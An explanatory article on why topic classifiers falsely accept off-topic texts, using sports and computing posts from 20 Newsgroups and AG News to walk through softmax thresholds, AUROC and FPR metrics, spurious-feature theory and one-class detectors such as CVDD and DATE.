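# How shared vocabulary makes topic classifiers accept off-topic texts: computing words in sports models

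## What does it mean for a topic classifier to accept a text it should reject?

A topic classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed list of subjects. It learns those subjects from examples that people have already sorted, and it tends to work well on new texts about the same subjects, which researchers call in-distribution. A text about any other subject is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier, and no label on the list is correct for it. If the classifier accepts an outlier as in-distribution, the error is called a false acceptance.

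A classifier that sorts posts from online discussion groups into baseball and hockey might label a post about a broken disk drive "baseball", with a probability of 98%, because a few words in the post also carried weight in the baseball examples. This example is invented, but *PnPOOD* (Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig, 2021), a paper on detecting outliers in text, includes a real case in the opposite direction, in which one of its classifiers for computing posts gave a score of 0.98 to a post about changing the springs on a Ford truck.

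### Scores and thresholds

A classifier of this kind cannot decline to answer. For each class on its list it computes a logit, a raw number that rises with the evidence for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the text, $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the sum runs over all $K$ classes. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the text is about. Suppose the disk-drive post gets a logit of 4.9 for baseball and 1.0 for hockey. The probability of baseball is then $e^{4.9}/(e^{4.9}+e^{1.0})$, or about 0.98. Logits of 1.9 and −2.0 would give the same probability, since only the difference between them matters. A post with little evidence for either sport can therefore get as high a probability as a match report, if its two logits are as far apart. The formula has no option for a text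 about neither sport, so 0.98 is only the probability of baseball rather than hockey.

The probability also rises quickly with the gap between the logits. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned against reading softmax probabilities as confidence in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, the top class received an average probability of 91%.

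They nonetheless found a use for the number. The probability of the top class, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

and it tends to be lower for outliers than for in-distribution inputs, even where both are high. That makes it possible to add a rejection rule after the classifier, without retraining anything. The operator picks a threshold $\gamma$. The system accepts the text if $\text{MSP}(x) \ge \gamma$ and rejects it otherwise. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, state the rule in this general form, so that other scores can take the place of MSP. Some tools turn the scale round. Song, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DEEPLENS*, an interactive program for inspecting outliers, compute 1 − MSP and flag whatever exceeds the threshold, which the user moves with a slider.

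A threshold's meaning depends on the classifier, because the lowest possible MSP is 0.5 with two classes but 0.25 with four. If on-topic and off-topic texts have overlapping scores, no threshold can eliminate both false acceptances and false rejections. A threshold of 0.99 would reject the disk-drive post, but it would probably reject many real baseball posts too.

Whether it is worse to wrongly accept a text or wrongly reject one depends on how the classifier's output is used. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) describes a document-processing platform where rejected texts go to a human reviewer. A wrongly rejected text takes up some of the reviewer's time, but a wrongly accepted one never reaches the reviewer, and the error is passed on to later steps. The same applies to chatbots. Rawat and colleagues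 consider company assistants that answer questions about personnel policy or computer faults and should pass anything else to another bot or a person. Arora and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers, and a more serious one of a medical chatbot that encounters a new variant of a disease. They also discuss comment moderation, where a classifier may flag a comment as toxic just because it mentions a demographic group. This resembles the baseball error, since in both cases a word influences the output even though its presence doesn't establish what kind of text it is.

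The problem also applies to large language models. *Beyond the Known* (2024) examines ChatGPT as a filter for systems that support a fixed set of intents (the purposes a user may have). ChatGPT receives a list of the supported intents and must decide whether a query belongs to one of them. Unlike a softmax over those intents, it can answer "none of these", but someone still has to define which queries count as supported.

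A one-class detector learns from a single topic, such as sports as a whole, and scores how far a new text departs from it. MSP is useless here because the softmax over one class is $e^{z}/e^{z}$, which equals 1 for every text. One alternative is density estimation, in which a language model fitted to the training texts assigns a probability to the new text, and the system rejects texts whose probability is low. The threshold works as before, but the detector now measures how typical a text is of one topic instead of choosing among several.

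### Measuring the errors

Ten invented posts show how researchers evaluate a rejection rule. Five are about sports, the in-distribution topic, and five are about computing. The table sorts them by MSP and shows each post's outcome at two thresholds.

| Post | MSP | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports 1 | 0.99 | accept | accept |
| Computing 1 (the disk drive) | 0.98 | accept | reject |
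| Sports 2 | 0.97 | accept | reject |
| Sports 3 | 0.94 | accept | reject |
| Sports 4 | 0.90 | accept | reject |
| Sports 5 | 0.85 | accept | reject |
| Computing 2 | 0.75 | reject | reject |
| Computing 3 | 0.65 | reject | reject |
| Computing 4 | 0.60 | reject | reject |
| Computing 5 | 0.55 | reject | reject |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each point on the curve stands for one threshold and shows what share of the positive class the rule catches there (the true-positive rate) and what share of the negative class it catches by mistake (the false-positive rate). The area is the chance that a random outlier gets a more outlying score, here a lower MSP, than a random in-distribution text. Five sports posts and five computing posts make 25 pairs. The computing post has the lower MSP in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84.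 The other four pairs all include the disk-drive post. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare but means it doesn't give the error rate at the threshold an operator has to choose. FPR@90 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 90% of the positive class. With only five posts in each class, catching at least 90% means catching all five.

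FPR@90 depends on which class is called positive. If the outliers (the computing posts) are positive, the threshold must be strict enough to reject all five, including the one at 0.98. A threshold of 0.985 does this, but it also rejects four of the five sports posts, so FPR@90 is 80%. This is the share of in-distribution texts wrongly flagged as outliers. If the sports posts are positive, the threshold must be loose enough to accept all five. A threshold of 0.85 does this but also accepts one of the five computing posts, so FPR@90 is 20%. Both figures come from the same ten scores, but only the second measures false acceptances.

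Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as positive and defines the false-positive rate as the chance that an in-distribution example raises a false alarm. Rawat and colleagues use the same definition, with the threshold set to catch 90% of outliers. Arora and colleagues also count misclassified in-distribution texts, but at 95%, and call the result FAR95. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) also reports a FAR@95, but it treats outliers as negative and so measures the share of outliers wrongly accepted. Baran and colleagues define FPR@95 without naming the positive class. A high FPR@90 from Rawat and colleagues therefore means that a threshold strict enough to catch 90% of outliers would also reject many genuine posts. It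 does not give the share of outliers wrongly accepted at a more practical threshold.

AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on which class is positive and how common that class is in the test set.

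### The two datasets

Much of the evidence on sports and computing comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Ken Lang gathered the posts at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s, according to computer scientist Andrew McCallum's data page. The UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) describes 20,000 posts, a thousand from each of 20 groups. One group covers baseball, one covers hockey, and five cover computing: graphics, Microsoft Windows, IBM PC hardware, Mac hardware and the X Window System. About 4% of the posts went to more than one group. The posts include subject lines, signatures and quotations from other posts. The version in the Python library scikit-learn, which has around 18,000 posts, keeps this material by default, as scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* explains, so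 a classifier can learn from signatures as well as from remarks about the game.

Work on this collection uses the label "sports" broadly. Rawat and colleagues merge the groups into broad domains, and their sports domain includes cars and motorcycles as well as baseball and hockey. The sports set of Baran and colleagues has four classes, which fits the same grouping. So a post about truck springs could count as a sports text that a computing classifier should reject.

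AG News consists of short news items. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) describes building it from a corpus of 496,835 articles. The dataset contains only the titles and descriptions of articles from the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech), with 30,000 training texts and 1,900 test texts per category. Sports has its own class, which suits a one-class detector, but computing shares Sci/Tech with the rest of science.

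### Near and far outliers, and two kinds of shift

Liu and colleagues call an outlier near if it comes from the same domain as the training data but from a different class, and far if it comes from another domain. A question about an account balance is a near outlier for a banking system that handles transfers. The question of who was the first American in space is a far outlier for a classifier that sorts film reviews by sentiment. Near outliers are usually harder to detect.

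A computing post sent to a sports classifier falls between a near outlier and a far one, because its topic is remote from sports but both kinds of post come from Usenet and are written in similar ways. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents a software library for building text classifiers, uses a finer scale that covers this case. The closest outliers on that scale are unseen classes from the same broad category. Next are "mid" outliers, which are classes from a different broad category of the same dataset, as computing is here. Texts from another dataset are further away, and gibberish is the furthest.

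Such scales rank outliers by subject and source, not by the number of shared words, which are words that occur in both the training topic and the outlier's topic. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) comes closer to that idea in its research on images. It introduces "adjacent" outliers, which overlap with the training data in as many features as possible, such as the same face with a different expression. A disk-drive post full of baseball words would be a mid outlier by topic but a much closer one by vocabulary.

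A separate distinction concerns what has changed between the training texts and the new one. Arora and colleagues split the features of a text $x$ into semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, whose distribution depends on the class $y$, and background features $\phi_b(x)$, whose distribution does not:

$$p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x)), \qquad p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x))$$

Semantic shift is a change in the first group and typically occurs when a new class appears. Background shift is a change in the second, such as a new genre or style. A sentiment classifier for film reviews faces background shift when it receives book reviews, because "book" replaces "movie" while the words of praise stay much the same. For the baseball and hockey classifier, a tweet about last night's baseball game is mainly a background shift, and the disk-drive post is a semantic shift.

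Only the disk-drive post clearly should be rejected. By the definition in the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a detector should flag texts to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under this definition, the tweet may well be one to accept, since its correct label is on the list and a decent classifier could find it.

The split also bears on MSP. Arora and colleagues assume that semantic and background features are independent, and then the background part is the same for every class and cancels out:

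$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\, p(y)$$

An ideal classifier's probabilities respond only to semantic features, which should make MSP better suited to new topics than to new styles. This argument relies on a clean division of features, which Arora and colleagues call a simplification. A shared word such as "drive" is hard to fit into that division. It may be evidence for the baseball class in the baseball posts but not in the disk-drive post, yet the classifier gives it the same weight in both.

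## How can a few words make a classifier confident about a text on another subject?

The simplest topic classifiers count the words in a text and ignore their order, an approach called bag of words. The error is easiest to trace in these classifiers because each word contributes separately to the result.

### From word counts to a probability

Training produces a number $\theta_{w,k}$ for each word $w$ and each class $k$. The logit of a class is a sum over the words in the text:

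$$z_k = b_k + \sum_w n_w(x)\,\theta_{w,k}$$

Here $n_w(x)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text $x$, and $b_k$ is a constant that reflects how common the class was in training. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits:

$$p(\text{baseball} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_w n_w(x)\,\theta_w\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The word's weight $\theta_w$ is its number for baseball minus its number for hockey, and $b$ is the difference between the two constants. The quantity in brackets is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of baseball to the probability of hockey. Each occurrence of a word adds its weight to the log-odds. Weights are positive for words more typical of baseball, negative for words more typical of hockey, and close to zero for words equally common in both ("team") or absent from both ("motherboard").

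A word with zero weight does not change the log-odds. Two hundred words about disk controllers may therefore have no effect on the probability, and only words typical of hockey can make the classifier less confident about baseball.

Words that move both logits by the same amount have no effect either. If "team" and "season" raised both logits by 3 and "motherboard" lowered both by 3, these words would be good evidence of whether a post is about sport, but they would not change the probability of baseball. A one-class detector has no second logit to subtract, so these effects don't cancel, but shared words can mislead it too.

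Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the same limitation applies well beyond word counts. In their example, a classifier for cats and dogs may be confident about a picture of an airplane if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither. They trace the problem to the training task, since a model that only has to tell trucks from cars doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

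Adding classes does not remove the problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a linear classifier on 15 of the 20 newsgroups and used the other five as outliers. Posts from the omitted groups received an average top probability of 65%, whereas an even spread over 15 classes would have given less than 7%. The AUROC for detecting these outliers was 0.75. They point out that the softmax is a smooth approximation of a function that picks one class, so an even spread is rare even when no class fits.

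### Two worked examples

The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose the classifier accepts a post if its top probability is at least 0.9 (log-odds of about 2.2), and that baseball and hockey were equally common in training, so $b = 0$. Someone writes, "A power surge hit my drive and now nothing will run." From the baseball posts, the classifier learned weights for "hit" (+1.4), "run" (+0.9) and "drive" (+0.6). The other words have no weight.

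| Words with weight | Log-odds | Probability of baseball | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit, run, drive | 2.9 | 0.948 | accept |
| hit, run | 2.3 | 0.909 | accept |
| hit, drive | 2.0 | 0.881 | reject |
| run, drive | 1.5 | 0.818 | reject |
| hit, run, drive, net (−1.2) | 1.7 | 0.846 | reject |

No single word is enough for acceptance here. "Hit" alone would give 0.802, which is below the threshold. The three words together pass it, but the post would fail without "hit" or without "run". In the last row, the writer has added a remark about "the net", meaning the internet. In the training posts, "net" is a hockey word, so it shifts the evidence towards hockey. The classifier now rejects the post, even though it contains more sports vocabulary, because the evidence no longer favours one sport so strongly.

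Repetition matters as well. Usenet replies often quote the post they answer, and a reply that quotes the whole sentence and repeats it would count each word twice. The log-odds would double to 5.8 and the probability would rise to 0.997. (Some classifiers average over the words instead of adding them up. In that case neutral words do dilute the others, provided that they are in the classifier's vocabulary.)

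The second example involves a computing word whose weight is an accident of the training data. Naive Bayes, a standard bag-of-words classifier, calculates weights directly from counts. The weight is the logarithm of the word's rate in baseball posts divided by its rate in hockey posts. Suppose that "software" occurs eight times in the baseball posts and once in the hockey posts, and that the two sets of posts have the same total length. Add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to every count so that no word gets a probability of zero, gives

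$$\frac{P(\text{software} \mid \text{baseball})}{P(\text{software} \mid \text{hockey})} = \frac{8+1}{1+1} = 4.5$$

and a weight of $\log 4.5$, or about 1.5. One occurrence of "software" in a new post gives a probability of 0.818, two give 0.953, and three give odds of $4.5^3$, or about 91 to 1, which is a probability of 0.989. A post that mentions software twice would already pass the threshold if its other words carried no weight.

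The eight occurrences might all come from one discussion of a program for keeping baseball statistics. If that discussion had taken place in the hockey group, the weight would have had the opposite sign. Naive Bayes also treats each occurrence as separate evidence, although a writer who has mentioned software once is quite likely to mention it again, so the probability rises faster than it should. "Motherboard" occurs in neither set, so it gets a ratio of 1/1 and a weight of zero, and cannot correct the error.

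### Three routes to a false acceptance

Shared vocabulary is easy to find in real texts. Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, extracted keywords from classes of Amazon product reviews by selecting the words that received the most attention in a trained language model. They counted these keywords in other classes, which they treated as outliers. Reviews of car products, for example, contained many of the keywords for irons. The count does not show how much this overlap changes a classifier's score, which depends partly on how the overlap arises.

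Some words, such as "hit", "run" and "drive", have one sense in sports and another in computing. Moon and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a class for the company Apple, which should reject the sentence "I ate an apple this morning" but may accept it because it contains the word "apple". A bag-of-words classifier cannot distinguish the two senses. Contextual language models such as BERT represent a word differently depending on the words around it, so "drive" next to "disk" may have a different effect from "drive" next to "left field".

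Current models are fairly good at telling word senses apart. *Inspicio* (2026), a paper on retrieving word senses in historical languages, reviews earlier tests in which the best large language models did nearly as well as specialised systems. They still made mistakes on rare or subtle senses and did worse than expert human annotators. Models also need context. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on the two senses of "may" and "must". Where the surrounding text did not settle the sense, the larger models trained on general text did better on whichever sense was more common, and small models trained on limited text did not learn to separate the senses reliably. These are grammatical words, so the result is only suggestive for "drive", but a short post with little context could plausibly cause the same difficulty.

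Even a model that can tell a word's senses apart may not do so after training on sports. If no baseball or hockey post mentions a disk drive, treating disk drives like drives in sports causes no errors during training. Moon and colleagues argue that BERT and similar models, once fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task), often rely on a few keywords instead of the whole context.

Computing words occur in sports writing because people write about statistics software, sports video games and computer rankings of teams. "Software" and "computer" have their ordinary meaning in these posts, so separating word senses doesn't help a model. It would have to use the rest of the post to tell whether the subject is the software or the baseball. Some cases have no clear answer, since a post about a program for baseball statistics could reasonably count as a baseball post.

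A contextual model may also ignore a word's skew in the training data, which in naive Bayes is the word's weight. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models use such skews when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, for example, "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. The researchers had a language model rewrite the sentences to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, then measured whether the probability of the associated label fell. Nine of ten patterns affected BERT, but only six affected RoBERTa, a similar model. On sentiment classification, they found no patterns that the models exploited. So a skew like that of "software" is a reason to suspect that a contextual classifier relies on the word, but one still has to test whether it does. These experiments covered the choice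 between known classes, so they don't show whether the same patterns make a model accept outliers.

**Closeness in embedding space.** A computing post can also gain sports evidence without containing a single word from the sports posts. Many classifiers represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers learned from a large body of text in such a way that words with similar uses have similar lists. A linear classifier on embeddings gives a word the weight $\theta_w = u \cdot v_w$, where $v_w$ is the word's embedding and $u$ is a list of numbers learned from the sports posts. Every word with an embedding then has a weight, including words that were absent from those posts. Suppose "average" has a weight of 1.2, and the embedding of "benchmark" equals 0.8 times that of "average" plus a part at right angles to $u$. "Benchmark" then has a weight of 0.96. (These numbers are invented too.)

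Contextual models usually turn the whole post into a single embedding, so the position of the post matters more than that of any one word. This can help, because a model trained on varied text may place computing posts far from sport. But the softmax probability depends on where the post lies relative to the boundary between baseball and hockey, so a post far from both classes can still get a high probability. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with simulated data, in which an outlier far from every class gets a high softmax probability because it lies to one side of the boundary.

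Training can also leave outliers close to known classes in a classifier's internal representation. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and the two overlapped heavily in its representation. A method that measures distance from the known classes reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Distance-based scores are one possible replacement for MSP, but they depend on what the classifier has learned to represent.

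### A proof that such inputs exist

Ming, Yin and Li (2021) prove a more general counterpart to the word-weight argument in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They divide an input's features into invariant features, which define its class, and environmental features, which often accompany the class without defining it. In photographs of waterbirds, beak shape is an invariant feature and a water background is an environmental one.

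This division produces two kinds of outlier. A spurious outlier, such as a photograph of a boat on water, shares environmental features with the training data but lacks the features that define a class. A non-spurious outlier, such as a photograph of a cat indoors, has neither kind of feature. For the baseball and hockey classifier, a computing post full of the word "software" is a spurious outlier. A post about printer fonts that contains no weighted words is a non-spurious outlier, and the bag-of-words classifier above would give it a probability of 0.5.

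Words with two senses, such as "hit", don't fit neatly into this scheme or into the split between semantic and background features. But the algebra requires only a feature that changes the classifier's score and also occurs in the outlier.

The theorem concerns two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, where $\eta$ is the probability of the first. It assumes that both sets of features follow normal distributions whose means point in opposite directions for the two classes:

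$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The data come from several environments, such as the different places where photographs were taken. The means and variances of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the environmental features differ.

If a feature $z$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and variance $\sigma^2$ in both, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is $2\mu \cdot z/\sigma^2$. The evidence is therefore linear in $z$, just as it is linear in word counts when each word has a fixed weight.

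The next step is to find a shortcut. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the environmental means are linearly independent, then some direction $p$ of length one satisfies $p \cdot \mu_e/\sigma_e^2 = \beta$ with the same positive $\beta$ in every environment. The combination $p \cdot z_e$ then predicts the class with the same weight everywhere, although it consists entirely of environmental features. A method that looks for evidence with a constant meaning across environments would have no reason to exclude it. The best linear classifier on the invariant features and this shortcut has the log-odds

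$$\frac{2\mu_{\text{inv}} \cdot z_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2} + 2\beta\, p \cdot z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Now take an outlier whose class-defining features $z_{\text{out}}$ are at right angles to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, which means that they favour neither class. The first term is zero and only the shortcut and the constant remain:

$$p(y=1 \mid x_{\text{out}}) = \sigma\Big(2\beta\, p \cdot z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\Big)$$

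This can take any value between 0 and 1. To reach a chosen confidence $c$, the outlier needs

$$p \cdot z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}$$

With equally common classes and $\beta = 1$, a value of 1.45 gives a confidence of 0.948, the same as for the post about the power surge, and a value of 2.3 gives 0.99. Ming and colleagues add that the result holds even if the outlier's class-defining features are random, as long as they are independent of both the class and the environmental features.

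The theorem shows that such inputs exist but not how often they occur. It also assumes a clean division of features, normal distributions and an optimal linear classifier, none of which holds exactly for text. Word counts, for example, are whole numbers and mostly zero, so they are not normally distributed. The conclusion still applies to a bag-of-words classifier, because any word with a positive weight can push the confidence arbitrarily close to 1 if it occurs often enough and nothing offsets it. In a real post, the length and subject limit how often a word appears.

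Ming and colleagues also give conditions under which a classifier that uses only the shortcut has a lower expected loss than one that uses only the invariant features. Ordinary training would then favour the shortcut.

### What happened in the experiments

To test the idea, Ming and colleagues trained image classifiers on three datasets, each with an identifiable environmental feature. Waterbirds shows two classes of bird against water or land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorts by whether the person's hair is grey. About 83% of the people with grey hair are men, and about 83% of the others are women. ColorMNIST contains the handwritten digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds, with two colours more common for each digit. The non-spurious outliers were unrelated images, such as indoor scenes, house numbers or textures.

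The table shows the share of outliers that MSP accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. In-distribution is the positive class, so these are false positive rates.

| Dataset | Spurious outliers | Spurious outliers accepted | Non-spurious outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Other digits on the same colours | 43% | 3% |
| Waterbirds | Water and land scenes | 75% | 48% |
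| CelebA | Bald men | 84% | 23% |

The predicted classes support the proposed explanation. The classifier labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. It labelled 86.5% of the bald men as having grey hair.

Ming and colleagues also varied how strongly the environmental feature correlated with the class, this time using the energy score, which is also computed from the logits. The clearest result came from ColorMNIST, where the share of spurious outliers accepted rose from 5% to 14% to 30% as the link between colour and digit grew from none to strong. Accuracy on ordinary test images, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, stayed above 99.9% throughout, so it did not reveal the problem.

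Results on the other two datasets are less clear. On Waterbirds, acceptance of spurious outliers was 60% when half the birds of each kind had the matching background, and 74% when the share was 70% or 90%. The standard deviation over four runs was about 12 or 13 percentage points, so the trend is uncertain. At the 50% share, the background carried no information about the bird, yet acceptance was still 60%, so a link between background and class cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the difficulty may be that the scenes look much like the training images. On CelebA, a modestly stronger link raised acceptance only from 70% to 71%.

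On Waterbirds, the average acceptance rate for non-spurious outliers also rose over the same three settings, from 19% to 37% and then to 51%. Relying on the background therefore seems to have made the score worse even for images that did not share that background.

Ming and colleagues also tested five training methods meant to make a classifier depend less on the environment. The best method lowered acceptance of spurious outliers from 71% to 69% on CelebA and from 74% to 71% on Waterbirds. Both drops are within the variation between runs. This is consistent with the theorem that a shortcut can look like an invariant feature.

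### How far the result carries over to text

These experiments all use images, as does the later work that builds on them most directly. Zohrabi and colleagues tested detection methods on five image datasets with spurious features. They add that a classifier relying on a spurious feature tends to be confident about outliers that have it and less confident about members of the class that lack it. A baseball post about parking at the stadium, with none of the usual words, could score lower than the post about the power surge. In that case, a stricter threshold would reject the baseball post first.

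Li and colleagues include a test on text, but it concerns a different kind of change and doesn't isolate the effect of shared words. They used a language model trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as in the experiments on "never". At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution pairs, scores based on the model's uncertainty accepted over 95% of pairs from a second collection, SNLI, and over 92% from a third, QNLI, which is close to what guessing would achieve. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so a good classifier could label its pairs correctly and arguably should accept them. QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, is a better analogue of an unfamiliar topic.

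Other results are more favourable to language models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that large language models can detect outliers well even without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on in-distribution text can improve detection. It takes these findings from the 2023 study by Liu, Zhan and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm them.

Letting a classifier answer "none of these" also seems to help. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a classifier that receives written descriptions of its categories together with an "Out of scope" category. In a test on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, it rejected as out of scope 891 of 1,000 unsupported requests, many of which were close to a supported one, and wrongly accepted the other 109 (about 11%). It also wrongly rejected 96 of 4,500 supported requests.

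Shared words also affected the dataset's own labels. Three requests about a lost school report card had the label for a lost bank card, and *Agentic Clustering* calls "Out of scope" the more accurate label.

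## Why does a detector trained only on sports make the same mistake?

"Motherboard" had no effect on the choice between baseball and hockey, but a detector trained only on sports has no second class to compare with, so an unfamiliar word counts against the post. This should make computing posts easier to reject. However, many such detectors average the evidence from all the words, and a post with several out-of-place words can still have an ordinary average. If the sports texts also mentioned computers, the computing words may not look out of place.

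### Distance from typical sports words

Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*, introduced a detector called Context Vector Data Description (CVDD). It starts from ready-made word embeddings of 300 numbers each, learned from large collections such as Wikipedia. A small network, the attention head, then gives each word a raw score $g_k(h_i)$ based on its embedding $h_i$. A softmax over the $T$ words of the text turns these scores into weights, and the head computes a weighted average of the embeddings:

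$$a_{k,i} = \frac{e^{g_k(h_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{g_k(h_j)}}, \qquad m_k = \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{k,i}\, h_i$$

CVDD has several heads, and each has its own context vector $c_k$, which stands for a theme in the training texts. The outlier score is the average cosine distance between the $r$ context vectors and the corresponding averages:

$$d(c_k, m_k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(c_k, m_k)\big), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} d(c_k, m_k)$$

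The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Training adjusts the heads and the context vectors together to make the distances small for the training texts. A penalty pushes the context vectors towards right angles with one another, which makes them more likely to cover different themes.

The weights in a text always add up to 1, so they only rank its words against each other. A head that has learned to pick out words like "game" and "season" may therefore give most of the weight to the few words in a computing post that resemble them. Suppose that four words in a post have embeddings that point the same way as the context vector, and that the other 16 are at right angles to it. All the embeddings have the same length. With equal weights the distance would be 0.38. If the head gives each of the four words a weight of 0.2 and each of the others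 0.0125, the distance falls to 0.015, which is close to a perfect match. (These numbers are invented.)

With fixed embeddings, CVDD is no better than a bag-of-words classifier at telling the senses of "drive" apart. Ruff and colleagues tried BERT's contextual embeddings instead, but saw no improvement that would justify the extra computation.

Ruff and colleagues tested CVDD on 20 Newsgroups after sorting the posts into six broad subjects and training a detector on each. None of the subjects covers only sport. The closest is "recreation", which also includes cars and motorcycles, but the ten top words of its best context all relate to sport, among them "game", "team", "season", "play" and "win". Some of these words plausibly appear in computing posts too, since people on computing newsgroups also discuss games and shorten Windows to "Win". Ruff and colleagues do not report how CVDD scored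 such posts.

Preparing the texts may have made the two subjects look more alike. The researchers removed numbers, punctuation, very common words and words shorter than three letters. These rules remove "PC" and "486" (a processor) but keep "hit", "run" and "win".

Averaging over the contexts also seems to lose information. With one set of embeddings, CVDD's average score reached an AUROC of at most 0.606 on recreation, while the best single context reached 0.851. Ruff and colleagues used the test labels to find that context, so an operator could not count on picking it. The average may do worse because it gives equal weight to contexts that have little to do with the topic. In the detector for computing posts, one of the three contexts had "windows", "software" and "disk" among its top words, but another had "get", "help", "thanks" and "appreciated", which people use to ask for help on any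 subject.

### Detecting replaced words

*DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) describes a detector that learns by looking for altered words. The training program splits a text from the chosen topic into tokens (words or pieces of words), hides some of them according to one of a fixed set of patterns, and fills the gaps with other tokens. In the paper's example, "bank hikes prices before election" becomes "bank hikes fees before referendum".

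A network called the discriminator then estimates whether each token is original or a replacement and identifies which pattern the program used. For AG News there were 50 patterns, each covering half of the tokens.

At test time, the program replaces nothing. The discriminator reads the text as it stands, and DATE averages the probabilities that each token is original:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(\text{token } i \text{ is original} \mid x)$$

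A low score marks an outlier. The discriminator has learned what belongs in sports writing, so it should flag more of the tokens in a text about something else.

Manolache and colleagues also tried using the highest softmax probability as a score, as MSP does. This is possible even with one topic because the training tasks supply artificial classes. This score reached an average AUROC of only 0.724 over the four AG News topics, compared with 0.900 for the average over tokens.

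The replacements can come from a language model, which proposes plausible words, or at random from the whole vocabulary. Random replacements did slightly better in the tests. They also make it easier to see why shared words matter. Suppose, as a simplification, that the discriminator sees only the token itself and not its context. Half the positions keep their original token and the other half get a random one from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. If the word $w$ makes up a share $f(w)$ of the sports texts, then

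$$P(\text{original} \mid w) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} f(w)}{\tfrac{1}{2} f(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{V}} = \frac{f(w)}{f(w) + 1/V}$$

A word that never occurs in the sports texts gets a zero probability of being original, because it appeared in the discriminator's training only as a replacement. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, about the size of BERT's, a word that occurs once in every 45,000 tokens of sports text gets a probability of 0.40, and one that occurs once in every 3,300 gets 0.90.

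*AD-NLP*, a benchmark for text anomaly detection (Bejan, Manolache and Popescu, 2023), gives an average length of 31 words for AG News. At that length, the 30,000 sports texts in the training set contain about 930,000 words, so the two rates correspond to roughly 20 and 280 occurrences. Under this simplified model, a few mentions of software would therefore not make "software" look normal, but regular coverage of sports video games might make "console" look normal. The real discriminator also uses context, which could raise or lower the probability in a particular post.

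### How an average hides unfamiliar words

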